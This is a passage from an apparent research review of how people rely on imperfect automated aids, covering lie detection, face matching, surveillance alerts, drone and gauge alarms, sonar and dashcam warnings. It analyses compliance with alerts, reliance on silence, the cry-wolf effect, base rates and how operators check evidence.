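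Loconte and colleagues also found that people's ratings were further from the model's score as its confidence grew, especially when it indicated a lie. Part of this comes from how they measured distance. Someone who ignores the model and leaves the slider at zero is 5 points from an indecisive score of 5 and 45 points from a very confident score of 45. Someone who goes halfway towards the model's score and then shifts 7 points towards "truthful" would end up 29.5 points from a "deceptive" score of 45 but 15.5 points from a "truthful" one, without reacting to the confidence or the accusation itself. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a confident accusation makes people less willing to follow the model.

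People made poor use of a good model in the study by Loconte and colleagues, which measured how well answers separated true statements from false ones on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The accurate model scored 0.90 alone, but people who used it scored only 0.76. People who used the poor model scored 0.57, which was not significantly different from the model's own 0.54. Judging by the gaps between the average answers in the table, people moved about 60% of the way toward the accurate model's answers and about 40% of the way toward the poor model's. In Wiczorek and Meyer's study, students who got no feedback also gave a good aid too little weight.

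Asking for an algorithm's verdict may make people more willing to accept an accusation. Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier lie-detection experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, in which some participants could choose whether to see an algorithm's prediction. Those who chose to see it were more likely to follow its accusations than people who saw predictions automatically. But the people who chose to see it may already have been more trusting or more suspicious.

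### What a face match means

Face recognition software compares two images and reports a match if their similarity score is above a threshold. When police compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, a match suggests that someone is wanted. But at passport control, a match clears the traveller, and a mismatch suggests a false identity. Most experiments show participants pairs of faces without either context, so neither answer puts anyone under suspicion.

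The verdict affects how people judge faces. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Labels giving an earlier identity decision influenced the ratings, whether the decision supposedly came from a computer or a person. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* summarises an earlier experiment in which labels from a fictitious algorithm were wrong on 20% of trials. People were less accurate on those trials, even though the researchers had told them to ignore the labels.

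This could work equally in both directions, with "match" labels producing more "match" answers and "mismatch" labels producing fewer. To detect a bias towards one verdict, researchers need an aid that gives wrong "match" and wrong "mismatch" labels equally often. Ng (2024) ran such a test in *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*. Her 100 participants judged 40 pairs of faces, half of them showing the same person. One group had no labels, one had labels that were always right, and one had labels wrong on six matching and six non-matching pairs.

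The unreliable labels made people more inclined to answer "match". People who saw them correctly identified 74% of matching pairs and 56% of non-matching pairs, compared with 67% and 64% in the group without labels. Their ability to tell the two apart hardly changed. This is weak evidence that aids generally push people towards "match", because each group had only 32 to 35 people and the difference barely reached statistical significance. Oddly, people whose labels were always right did no better than people without labels, which suggests that many of them paid the labels little attention.

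Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, came closer to a judge-then-advise design. They tested 160 people first without an aid and then, on different faces, with one that was 95% accurate. Overall accuracy rose from 82% to 91%. Each person also saw the aid make two mistakes, one false match and one false mismatch. Among the 130 people who said they trusted the aid, those who judged these difficult pairs without its verdict got an average of 1.55 out of 2 right, and those who saw the wrong verdict got 1.06. Carragher and colleagues don't report the two mistakes separately, so we can't tell which false verdict swayed people more.

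A false match would be hard to catch even if the software's verdict did not influence the reviewer. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of different people whom four commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. They mixed these with some true matches and showed them to 801 untrained reviewers without revealing the algorithms' decisions. Reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the least strict of three threshold ranges and 21% of those from the strictest. A strict threshold removes the easy errors and leaves pairs who look very much alike, so the software and the reviewer tend to fail on the same faces.

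Strict thresholds still leave fewer false matches after review. From the least strict range to the strictest, the algorithms' false matches became about a hundred times rarer, while the share that reviewers failed to catch rose only by a factor of two and a half. Reviewers recognised only 67% of the true matches, which the researchers had chosen to be difficult. If these had been alerts, reviewers would have dismissed about a third of them. Their error rates can't show how people respond to a conflict with the algorithm, because the reviewers never learned when they disagreed with it.

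### Trained and untrained people watching video

Ameen, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Security Systems*, used a task much closer to real surveillance. Thirty people, randomly assigned to receive training or no training, watched a 20-minute video of a crowd and pointed out abnormal behaviour that might disturb it. Everyone watched first without help and then, two weeks later, with software that detected abnormal behaviour.

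With the software, the untrained group detected 14.5 more incidents on average but also made 8.6 more mistakes. The trained group detected 18.3 more incidents with no significant change in mistakes. The untrained and trained groups also responded faster, by 1.8 and 1.1 seconds respectively.

Untrained people may have accepted false alerts that trained people rejected. The experiment can't confirm this, because Ameen and colleagues recorded no judgment before each alert and did not separate responses to alerts from responses to silence. The extra mistakes could equally have come from people becoming more willing to report anything unusual. The session with software always came second, apparently with the same video, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

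### Why direction might matter

Four factors could explain any difference in how people respond to "threat" and "clear": how serious each error is, reluctance to accuse, how easily people can check the verdict, and how common threats are. None of these experiments varied one factor while holding the others constant, but the results are still evidence for or against some of them.

If the main reason is the harm a mistake would do, people should demand more evidence for whichever verdict would be worse to get wrong. The drone-strike results fit this explanation, since wrongly accepting "enemy" could kill civilians and people were slower to accept "enemy" than "ally". The difference was also larger for the decision to fire than for the identification. In surveillance, a missed attack is usually much worse than a needless visit by a guard, so the same reasoning predicts the opposite pattern,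 in which operators accept an alert more readily than the absence of one.

Operators may not weigh the two mistakes that way, however. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are equally bad. An operator who goes along with a system that raises no alert has done nothing visible, while one who sends guards after an innocent man has done something the man can complain about. A false alarm may therefore be worse for the operator personally than a missed threat.

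In the drone-strike task, calling people enemies could get them killed, so reluctance to accuse and concern about the harm of a mistake predict the same result. Reluctance to accuse also fits the lie-detection results. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people may assume honesty unless something makes them suspicious, as truth-default theory holds, or may want to avoid the social repercussions of calling someone a liar. Their participants had little reason to worry about repercussions, because they never met the people who wrote the statements and heard of no consequences for them. A general habit of believing people is therefore the more likely cause.

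Ng's participants may have shifted towards "match" despite this reluctance because a "match" answer in their task accused nobody. The two explanations would lead to different responses in a control room. If operators are reluctant to accuse, they should resist an alert about a man loitering by a door more than one about an unattended bag, even if the two mistakes would be equally harmful.

People don't always favor the harmless verdict. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, they had rejected their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. They were under extreme stress and believed they were about to be attacked. One case can't establish a pattern, but it suggests that fear of missing a threat can lead people to reject a "clear" verdict.

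How often people give way depends partly on whether they can check the evidence. In the drone-strike task, the symbol had disappeared, so people could compare the robot's verdict only with their memory, and they reversed most of their answers. In the aircraft task, they had a clear set of features to check and gave way much less. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where more of the aircraft was hidden. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found a similar effect when masks covered part of the face.

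These comparisons don't show whether the direction of the software's answer matters, because people could check "enemy" or "match" just as well as "ally" or "mismatch". In a control room, an alert shows the operator where to look, and silence doesn't. In the alleyway experiment, all twenty people in the pilot test spotted the woman once they knew to look for her. Suppose an alert cuts the share of real incidents that an operator overlooks from 20% to 2%. In the earlier worked example, the chance that an alert is correct when the operator still sees nothing would then fall from 7.5% to 0.8%. That is below the 2% threshold for acting, so the operator would be right to dismiss the alert.

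She gets no such help when the software raises no alert. She can look more closely at the man she suspects, but she can't tell whether the software classified him as harmless or failed to detect him. A harmless classification would be some evidence that he is innocent, but a missed detection would be almost no evidence either way.

Base rates can't directly explain the drone-strike or lie-detection results, because threats made up half of the cases in both. People may still have brought expectations from everyday life, where most statements are true. Base rates may explain why Edakoth and colleagues' reviewers leaned towards "different" while Ng's participants leaned towards "match", since three-quarters of the reviewers' pairs showed different people, compared with half of Ng's. At passport control, nearly everyone is genuine, which pulls judgments towards "match". *Automated face recognition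 assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that the software helps people with these rare mismatches but can also bias them.

In surveillance, base rates could have a larger effect than any of the differences in these experiments. In the worked example, only 27% of alerts are correct, compared with 99.8% of silences. Even an unbiased operator would therefore have reason to reject far more alerts than silences, so frequent dismissals would not be evidence that she resists accusations. To test for that bias, researchers would need to compare her decisions with the predictive value of each output and the consequences of each type of mistake at her site.

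## How false alarms and misses change later answers

Operators rarely know how accurate new software is. They learn it from the mistakes they notice, and each mistake may change how they respond to the next alert or to the lack of one. Researchers disagree about whether false alarms and misses affect different kinds of response, and about which does more harm. None of their experiments used security cameras. The closest used footage from cars and trains, and the rest used simulated drones, sonar images and blurred digits.

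### Meyer's account

Meyer, who separated compliance with alerts from reliance on silence, predicted that false alarms would mainly reduce compliance and misses would mainly reduce reliance on silence. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) explains the reasoning. People should comply more when a larger share of alerts is correct, and rely on silence more when it is correct more often. False alarms mainly lower the share of alerts that are correct, while misses mainly lower how often silence is correct.

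Suppose the software in a station keeps flagging a cleaner's trolley as an abandoned bag. At first the operator stops what she is doing and opens the camera. After a few false alarms she finishes her other work first, and takes longer to make sure when she looks. Eventually she may ignore the alerts altogether, including the correct ones. This declining response to alerts is called the cry-wolf effect. According to Meyer, her behaviour between alerts should stay the same, because a false alarm doesn't suggest that the software misses real bags.

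Now suppose the software rarely raises a false alarm but has missed two thefts that she happened to see. She can no longer rely on it to catch every theft, so she starts checking the cameras herself. That takes attention from her other tasks, such as following a suspect on the spot monitor or answering the radio. But when an alert comes, she should open it at once, because the alerts have usually been correct.

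### Where pilots looked

Dixon and Wickens tested this account with pilots who flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched four gauges for system failures, with an alarm to help them. According to the summary in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), more misses affected only pilots' reliance on the alarm's silence, while more false alarms seemed to affect both that reliance and their responses to alarms. The second result was uncertain because the measures were too coarse to detect small effects and pilots encountered only two or three of the alarm's main type of error.

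In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) repeated part of this work with an eye tracker. They split 39 student pilots into four groups and included ten system failures. The false-alarm-prone aid gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the miss-prone aid missed three failures and gave one false alarm.

| Aid | Share of gaze on gauges | First look after an alert | Failures detected when busy | Response time when busy |
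|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 19 s (after the failure) | 92% | 11.5 s |
| Always right | 5.7% | 4.5 s | 100% | 4.8 s |
| False-alarm-prone | 11.3% | 16 s | 42% | 23.3 s |
| Miss-prone | 18.6% | 4.0 s | 58% | 14.8 s |

Most of this fits Meyer's account. Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges more than pilots with no aid, but they responded to its alerts as fast as pilots whose aid was perfect. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds to look, almost as long as pilots who had no alert. They then seem to have cross-checked the gauges for several more seconds before answering.

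The delay is striking because the false-alarm-prone aid's alerts were still fairly accurate. If all ten failures were real, 9 of its 12 alerts were correct (75%), compared with 7 of the miss-prone aid's 8 (88%). However, the researchers had told pilots which kind of error to expect, so some of the delay may come from this advance notice rather than from the false alarms themselves.

Workload also mattered. When pilots were only steering, every group detected every failure. The large differences between groups appeared when a failure happened while pilots were inspecting a target.

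Unexpectedly, pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid spent about twice as much of their time looking at the gauges as those with the perfect aid, although both aids caught nearly all failures. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the false alarms had made pilots suspicious of the whole system. Each group had about ten pilots, and several differences were only marginally significant, so this result is weak evidence and needs a better test.

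### False alarms that affect both behaviours

Dixon and colleagues designed that test, which is also described in a 2007 journal article. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. Each student did 80 trials, half of which included a system failure. After each trial, a green or red flash showed whether the student's answer was right.

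The aids made errors far more often than in the drone experiments. One aid announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, so 56% of its alerts were correct. The other gave no false alarms but announced only 8 of the 40 failures, so it was right 56% of the time when it stayed silent. Other students had a perfect aid or no aid. The researchers again told students which kind of error to expect.

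Misses had the effect Meyer predicted. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to a true alert in 0.37 seconds, as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds), but they steered worse because they kept checking the gauge. False alarms slowed the response to a true alert to 1.69 seconds, longer than students with no aid took. False alarms also lowered detection sensitivity (d′) to 2.04, compared with 2.61 for the miss-prone aid and 3.03 for no aid.

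False alarms also made steering worse before any alert had sounded. Students whose aid gave false alarms but never missed a failure could have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded, yet they steered significantly worse than students with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms made students rely less on the aid's silence, as well as comply less with its alerts.

That conclusion holds for the students' attention more than for their answers. In silence, students with the false-alarm-prone aid reported no failure 92% of the time, almost the same as the 93% for the perfect aid. They looked at the gauge more, but they did not contradict the aid's silence more often. (The false-alarm-prone aid was silent on only 8 of the 80 trials, so the comparison is rough.)

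Dixon and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the extra looking. The frequent alarms may have distracted the students, or false alarms may be so noticeable that people come to regard the aid as generally faulty. The students may also have looked ahead so that they would already know the state of the gauge when the next alert came. In that case, they would not have distrusted the aid's silence. Looking ahead makes sense when nearly half of all alerts are false and each one needs checking.

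### A test with both kinds of error

Aids that make only one kind of error are unusual, and people may notice that their alerts, or their silences, are always right. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore tested aids that made both kinds. They asked 60 students to look for the digit 3 in a blurred grid of nine digits shown for two seconds. Before each image, the aid showed a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". Half of the images contained a 3. Students lost ten points for either a miss or a false alarm, and learned after every trial whether they had been right.

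Wiczorek and colleagues changed the accuracy of one cue at a time. For two groups, red cues were correct 90% of the time and green cues either 75% or 95%. The other two groups had the same accuracies with the colors swapped. As in the factory task, they measured how far each cue shifted a student's response criterion from where it was without cues.

Students complied with red cues about equally whether green cues were correct 75% or 95% of the time. But they relied on green cues only when red cues were 95% correct. When red cues were 75% correct, green cues had no detectable effect on students' criterion, even though green cues were still correct 90% of the time and students should have given them the same weight in both groups.

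A general impression of the aid's accuracy can't explain this result. The share of correct cues rose from about 81% to 92% in both comparisons, so such an impression should have changed compliance as much as it changed reliance on silence. The distraction of frequent alarms can't explain it either, because a cue came before every image. But each group had only 15 students, so the study could have failed to detect a small effect of misses on compliance.

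Wiczorek and colleagues offer two explanations. People may pay more attention to events with an alert, even when false alarms and misses are equally visible. Or they may be more afraid of missing a target than of raising a false alarm, so any doubt about the aid makes them stop relying on its "no threat" cue.

### Whether trust explains the effect

A newer experiment found a more even pattern. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor simulated drones with an aid that warned of collisions. They made the aid's false alarms and misses equally noticeable. People complied more with the miss-prone aid's warnings and relied more on the false-alarm-prone aid when it was silent, as Meyer predicted. These results compare the two faulty aids only with each other, not with a perfect one, so they can't show whether false alarms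 also slightly reduced reliance on silence.

Trust ratings, however, fell by similar amounts with either kind of error. Yamani (2025), who co-authored the study, adds in the presentation *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* that the faulty aids were right 70% of the time and that trust grew during the session only when the aid was perfect. Yamani also reports a mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another through a third. Errors changed compliance partly through trust, but trust did not explain their effect on reliance on silence.

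If people trusted both faulty aids about equally, trust is unlikely to explain why the two kinds of error had different effects. People followed one aid when it gave an alert and the other when it gave none, perhaps because they had learned which of each aid's outputs tended to be wrong.

### False alarms that people don't recognise

People can learn from a false alarm only if they find out that it was false. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) asked 70 adults, mostly young women from one university, to look for mines in sonar images. An aid drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. The images came in blocks of 100, and half of them in each block contained a mine. The aid was right on 83% of images in every block, but its threshold changed between blocks.

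| Setting | False alarms | Misses | Alerts that were correct | Silences that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low false-alarm rate | 6 | 11 | 87% | 80% |
| High false-alarm rate | 12 | 5 | 79% | 88% |

Only half of the participants knew the false-alarm rate before each block. Nobody got feedback on their answers after training.

The participants who didn't know the rate reported mines more readily when the aid gave more false alarms, the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. Knocton and colleagues suggest that these participants were following the aid too closely. But the aid drew 57 boxes at the high setting and 45 at the low one, so participants would have reported more mines at the high setting even if they accepted the same share of boxes in both blocks.

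People who knew the rate answered in much the same way at both settings. They trusted the aid modestly more than the others did, but they were not significantly better at finding mines. Neither setting helped participants much. They were right on 81% to 82% of images with the aid, compared with 84% in the second unaided block.

The share of alerts that were correct might be more useful to operators than the false-alarm rate, and Knocton and colleagues recommend testing this. In the worked 1,000-clip example, 73% of alerts were false even though the false-alarm rate was 5%.

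### Warnings that drivers ignored

*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) used real dashcam video, which is closer to surveillance because events unfold over time and most of what the viewer sees is irrelevant. Participants watched clips of one to five seconds and looked for hazards that would have needed an immediate response. The warning was three short beeps.

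In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and 46 young drivers reported whether it was on the left or the right. In one block, beeps sounded in only 80% of the clips, so the system sometimes missed a hazard but never gave a false alarm. The beeps made drivers faster, by about 400 milliseconds when they came half a second before the hazard. Even beeps that started a tenth of a second after the hazard helped. When the system missed a hazard, drivers responded about as fast as they did in a separate block without warnings.

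In the second experiment, 48 other drivers had to decide whether each clip contained a hazard, and half of the clips did not. The beeps were right 80% of the time for half of these drivers and 50% of the time, no better than chance, for the rest. Neither version made drivers faster or more accurate at detecting hazards. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were at least 12 times as likely if the beeps had no effect as if they had one.

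Drivers were right to ignore beeps that were no better than chance, but the 80% version carried useful information. They had time to use it, since the beeps sounded as a hazard began and drivers took an average of 1.67 seconds to respond. They also noticed the beeps, which made them quicker to report "no hazard" in safe clips.

Song and Wolfe attribute much of the difference between their experiments to false alarms, and suggest that drivers may stop listening after a certain number. Drivers with the 80% version heard 20 false alarms in one session, compared with eight or fewer in some driving-simulator studies where people still complied. But the experiments don't separate the effect of false alarms from the effects of other changes to the task. In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and the beeps signaled when to respond. In the second, some clips had no hazard, and drivers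 had to decide whether there was one. They were already right about 93% of the time, so the beeps could not improve their accuracy much.

A false alarm may also do less harm when people can see a reason for it. Song and Wolfe cite driving studies that distinguish false alarms from unnecessary ones, in which the danger was plausible but did not occur. Drivers complied more with systems that gave unnecessary alarms than with those that gave false ones, and rated those systems more highly. By that reasoning, an alert about a man climbing a fence to fetch his football should do less harm than one about a moving shadow.

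### Mistakes that people judge more harshly

In the experiments so far, every false alarm counted the same, and so did every miss. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) varied what was at stake. In each of three experiments, 33 participants saw sequences of ten railway images next to copies in which an AI system had supposedly highlighted every person it detected. They rated the system's performance from 0 to 100. Müller had actually placed the highlights by hand.

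In the second experiment, participants gave perfect detection an average of 95 points, sequences with a false alarm 79 and sequences with a miss 65. But their ratings for misses depended heavily on where the missed person was. They gave a miss 38 points when the person was on the tracks close to the train and 80 when the person was far away and off the tracks. When the person or object was off the tracks, participants rated misses lower than false alarms only if that person or object was close to the train.

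Participants gave these ratings although Müller had told them that the system could not assess danger and only had to detect people. They seem to have judged the system partly on whether it would prevent an accident.

Participants also rated the system lower when it missed someone who was easy to see. In the first experiment, the rating was 54 points after such misses, compared with 66 after misses of people who were small, partly hidden or in an unusual posture. Visibility may not be the only reason, because the people who were easy to see also tended to be closer to the train. When a sequence contained both a miss and a false alarm, the false alarm lowered the rating by 6 points, compared with 16 when it was the only mistake.

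The consequences of a false alarm matter too. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people imagined that they were either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. Each person saw 14 images with an AI system's verdict on each. The system either made no mistakes or wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or in between. A separate group of 117 people had judged which of these mistakes were severe.

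Trust was lowest after a severe mistake on the last image, at 2.72 out of 5, compared with 3.35 after a minor mistake there. One participant wrote that the system "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one". Some people who saw an early mistake said the later correct verdicts had restored their confidence. However, people rated their trust just after the last image, so the low ratings may partly reflect how recent the mistake was. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no mistake, the combined effect of severity and timing was no longer statistically significant.

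Freel and colleagues found significant differences between individual groups only in the military task, and conclude that people are less forgiving when the stakes are high. Their data support this conclusion only weakly. The overall analysis showed no significant effect of the task, and each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in the moderation task.

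Both studies measured opinions rather than decisions. Jackson and colleagues found that similar trust ratings can accompany different behaviour, so an operator who rates the software poorly after a serious mistake may still answer the next alert the same way.

### Which error does more harm

The best evidence that false alarms do more harm than misses comes from Dixon and colleagues. Students in their study detected fewer failures and responded more slowly with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the miss-prone one, and they steered no better. Wiczorek and colleagues also found that false alarms can stop people from using a trustworthy "no threat" cue.

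By contrast, Müller's participants clearly judged misses more harshly than false alarms. Wiczorek and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance on silence, while compliance with alerts fell only after a larger drop in their accuracy. In the eye-tracking experiment, pilots with the miss-prone aid found 61% of the extra targets on the ground, compared with 75% for pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid, though the differences between the groups were only marginally significant.

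Müller suggests that false alarms looked worse in earlier studies because the tasks were hard and people overlooked many of the misses. An earlier comparison she cites found that easy misses and easy false alarms reduced trust by similar amounts, and Jackson and colleagues found the same when they made the errors equally noticeable. Differences in how obvious the errors were probably explain much of the disagreement about trust. They don't explain why Wiczorek and colleagues' students reacted more broadly to false alarms than to misses, since those students received a cue and feedback on every trial.

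Task difficulty alone has no consistent effect. False alarms did harm with the hard gauge in Dixon and colleagues' study, but drivers also ignored warnings in Song and Wolfe's second experiment, where the task was easy enough that drivers found most hazards without help. How busy people are seems to matter more, since neither false alarms nor misses hurt the pilots' detection of failures while they were only steering.

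The sonar experiment may have found no cry-wolf effect because its participants never learned which alerts were false, whereas people in the gauge, digit and dashcam experiments found out after every trial. The sonar aid's alerts were also more often correct than those of Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm-prone aid (at least 79%, against 56%), which may be another reason.

The consequences of each error explain most of the gap in Müller's ratings, since the gap disappeared when nobody was close to the train. They can't explain the results of the digit task, where participants lost ten points for either error. So people can consider a miss the worse mistake and still change their behaviour more after false alarms.

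The rarity of incidents matters more in surveillance than any of these factors. The software in the worked example flags 90% of incidents and 5% of innocent clips. Raising its threshold until it flags only 0.1% of innocent clips, with d′ still at 2.9, would reduce the share of incidents it catches to about 44%.

| In 1,000 clips with 20 incidents | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 67 | 10 |
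| Alerts that are correct | 27% | 90% |
| Missed incidents | 2 | 11 |
| Silences that are correct | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| Cost if the operator follows the software | 149 | 566 |

Raising the threshold more than triples the share of alerts that are correct, but hardly changes the share of silences that are correct. An operator who learns from experience would therefore notice false alarms much more than misses, even if she gave both the same weight. Yet if a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless dispatch, the high threshold does almost four times as much harm as the low one.

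The cry-wolf effect could reverse that result. If the operator dismissed a fixed share of the low-threshold software's alerts without looking, true and false alike, the high threshold would become the better choice once that share reached about half. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment stayed well below that point, reporting 93% of the failures that the false-alarm-prone aid announced. The pilots in the eye-tracking experiment detected only 42% of failures with the false-alarm-prone aid when they were busy. A low threshold therefore looks like the better choice if someone in the control room has time to open the alerts, but it is doubtful otherwise.

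### What an operator's log would show

Dixon and colleagues report how often students agreed with each kind of output, and we can use these figures to log what the students did in the 80 trials.

| What the log records | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 72 | 8 |
| Alerts after which students reported a failure | 67% | 100% |
| Response time after a true alert | 1.7 s | 0.4 s |
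| Silent trials on which students reported a failure | 8% | 52% |

An operator's log should differ in the same directions, though by different amounts because incidents are rare. With the low threshold, her log for 1,000 clips would hold 67 alerts, most of which she dismissed. If false alarms had affected her, she would take longer to open the camera after an alert as the weeks passed, and she might also spend longer on each clip. She would not respond to some alerts. Correct alerts that she opened late or never opened would be a clearer sign of the cry-wolf effect than a high dismissal rate, which is expected because most alerts at this threshold are false.

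With the high threshold, the log would contain about ten alerts, most of which the operator opened within seconds and acted on. If she had learned that the software misses incidents, the log would also contain many actions she took without an alert, such as switching to other cameras and reporting incidents the software had not flagged.

But an operator may never learn that her software misses incidents. The students found out about every miss at the end of the trial, whereas an incident that both the operator and the software overlook leaves no entry in the log. She might keep accepting the few alerts she gets and checking nothing else, and her log would look the same as the log of an operator whose software catches everything. To tell the two apart, a supervisor would have to take incidents reported by other people, such as passengers, shop staff or the police, and check whether the cameras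 had recorded them without an alert.

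## Getting more information before deciding

An operator who doubts the software can replay the clip, switch to another camera, open the raw data behind the alert or ask a colleague. The software may also show information she didn't ask for, such as a confidence score, a reason for the alert or a box around part of the picture.

A second camera usually gives the operator new evidence about the scene, but a confidence score or an explanation comes from the same software that produced the alert. If the software has misread the scene, its explanation will probably be wrong too.

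Few experiments on either kind used surveillance video. In most of the experiments, people looked for threats in drone photographs or X-ray images, answered questions about news clips, or judged alerts about cyber-attacks.

### Counting the checks

If the evidence is on the same screen as the alert, a participant can check it at a glance without leaving any record for researchers. Schuler's (2024) University of Michigan dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, addressed this problem in a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once. Participants followed 74% of alerts on average in studies where researchers couldn't tell whether they had checked the evidence, and followed 44% without checking in studies where researchers could tell. The two figures come from different experiments, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it suggests that many people who seem to obey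 an alert have looked at the evidence first.

Schuler then ran an experiment that recorded every check. Each of 125 students did 100 ten-second trials as a drone operator. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross-hair, for up to 10 points per trial, and reported whether any of four photographs showed a person, for up to 5 points. At the start of each trial, an aid indicated whether the photographs showed a person. Students could open only the steering display or the photographs at one time, so opening the photographs counted as a check. The photographs always showed the correct answer.

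The aid caught 80% of threats and gave a false alarm on 40% of safe trials. Threats appeared on 10% of trials for one group of 25 students and on up to 50% for others, so the share of alerts that were correct ranged from 18% to 67%. Schuler didn't tell the students these figures, so they had to learn from the feedback after each trial.

Schuler also calculated the best strategy. Steering scores were 3.97 points lower on average in trials with a check. A check is most useful when an alert is as likely to be right as wrong, and even then it raises the expected detection score by only 2.5 points, from 2.5 to 5. On these figures, students should never have checked. They should have ignored every alert if fewer than half were correct, followed every alert if more than half were, and trusted the system whenever it gave no alert.

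The table shows what the five groups did in the last 25 trials.

| Alerts that were correct | Best response to an alert | Followed unchecked | Ignored unchecked | Checked | Silences that were correct | Silences checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Ignore | 6% | 36% | 59% | 96% | 33% |
| 33% | Ignore | 18% | 28% | 54% | 92% | 37% |
| 46% | Ignore | 29% | 5% | 65% | 87% | 66% |
| 57% | Follow | 53% | 7% | 40% | 82% | 31% |
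| 67% | Follow | 54% | 2% | 44% | 75% | 55% |

Every group had checked more at the start, when the groups checked between 63% and 85% of alerts. Four of the five groups also moved towards the best response. The exception was the group whose alerts were correct 46% of the time, which followed more of them as the session went on.

By Schuler's standard, students still checked far too often. But that standard depends on Schuler's estimate that each check lost a student 3.97 points, which came from comparing trials with and without a check. If students who steered badly also checked more, the true loss was smaller. If it was 2 points, the two groups whose alerts were correct 46% and 57% of the time would have been right to check every alert.

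Checking less also made some answers worse. In the three groups with the most accurate alerts, the share of correct answers after an alert fell by 5 to 10 percentage points between the first and last quarters. Total scores still rose by more than 40 points per quarter because steering improved. Checking less was worthwhile for the students, who lost only 5 points for missing a threat, but it could be a serious mistake for an operator whose misses are 50 times as bad as needless dispatches.

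### Do people check alerts more than silences?

In Schuler's meta-analysis, people looked for more information before deciding in an average of 59% of cases with an alert and 35% of cases without one, although the first figure comes from only three papers and the second from two.

People probably check alerts more often than silences mainly because alerts are less often correct. Across the studies, the share of alerts that people checked fell by about 5 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share that were correct. For silences the drop was about 9 points, but the difference between the two slopes was only marginally significant. When alerts and silences are about equally accurate, the pattern can reverse. In the bottom row of the table, silences were correct slightly more often than alerts, yet students checked more of the silences. Schuler cites Gérard and Manzey's suggestion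 that people try especially hard to avoid errors of omission, which would explain the reversal.

In surveillance, alerts are correct much less often than silences, so an operator who decides what to check based on accuracy would check alerts far more often than silences. Nothing would prompt her to check a silence, either, whereas each of the students' trials began with a verdict on four particular photographs.

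### How checking becomes a habit

In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students do the same task with an aid whose alerts were correct 70% of the time and whose silences were correct 84% of the time. Between the first and last quarters of the session, the share of alerts that students followed without checking rose from 29% to 54%, and the share of silences they accepted without checking rose from 44% to 65%.

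Few students gradually matched their behavior to the aid's accuracy, although these averages make it look as if they did. By the last quarter, 16 students followed more than 90% of alerts without checking, and 15 followed fewer than 10% without checking. For silences, the numbers were 20 and 6.

Schuler and Yang describe the students with low rates of unchecked compliance as having discarded the aid. Their measure can't show this, because a student who opens the photographs after every alert and then acts on them also scores zero. Schuler's dissertation separates checking alerts from ignoring them. In the group whose alerts were correct 67% of the time, seven of 25 students ended up checking at least 90% of alerts, and none ignored that many. Most of the 15 students in the earlier experiment therefore probably checked the alerts carefully.

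A control room's records would have the same ambiguity. If a supervisor counts only how often operators act on an alert immediately, an operator who examines each alert first will look the same as one who ignores them all.

### When there is little time

People are more likely to skip checking an alarm when they are busy. Schuler summarises four experiments by Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical plant. When participants couldn't check alarms and few alarms were correct, they ignored many of them. Once they could check, they ignored far fewer, even when checking was made more laborious. But when their other task became more demanding, they ignored alarms again. The chance to check can therefore reduce the cry-wolf effect, as long as the operator has time to use it.

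Time pressure can instead make people follow a very accurate aid. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises research by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply and did as well as the aid or better. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, warn that time pressure can also make people use an aid less accurately and increase their perceived workload.

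These findings are compatible. If the aid is better than the person, hurrying improves the results because it stops the person from overruling the aid. Most surveillance alerts are false, so a hurried operator who follows them all will send guards to many scenes where nothing is wrong, and one who ignores them all will miss nearly everything the software catches.

### Asking an assistant about video

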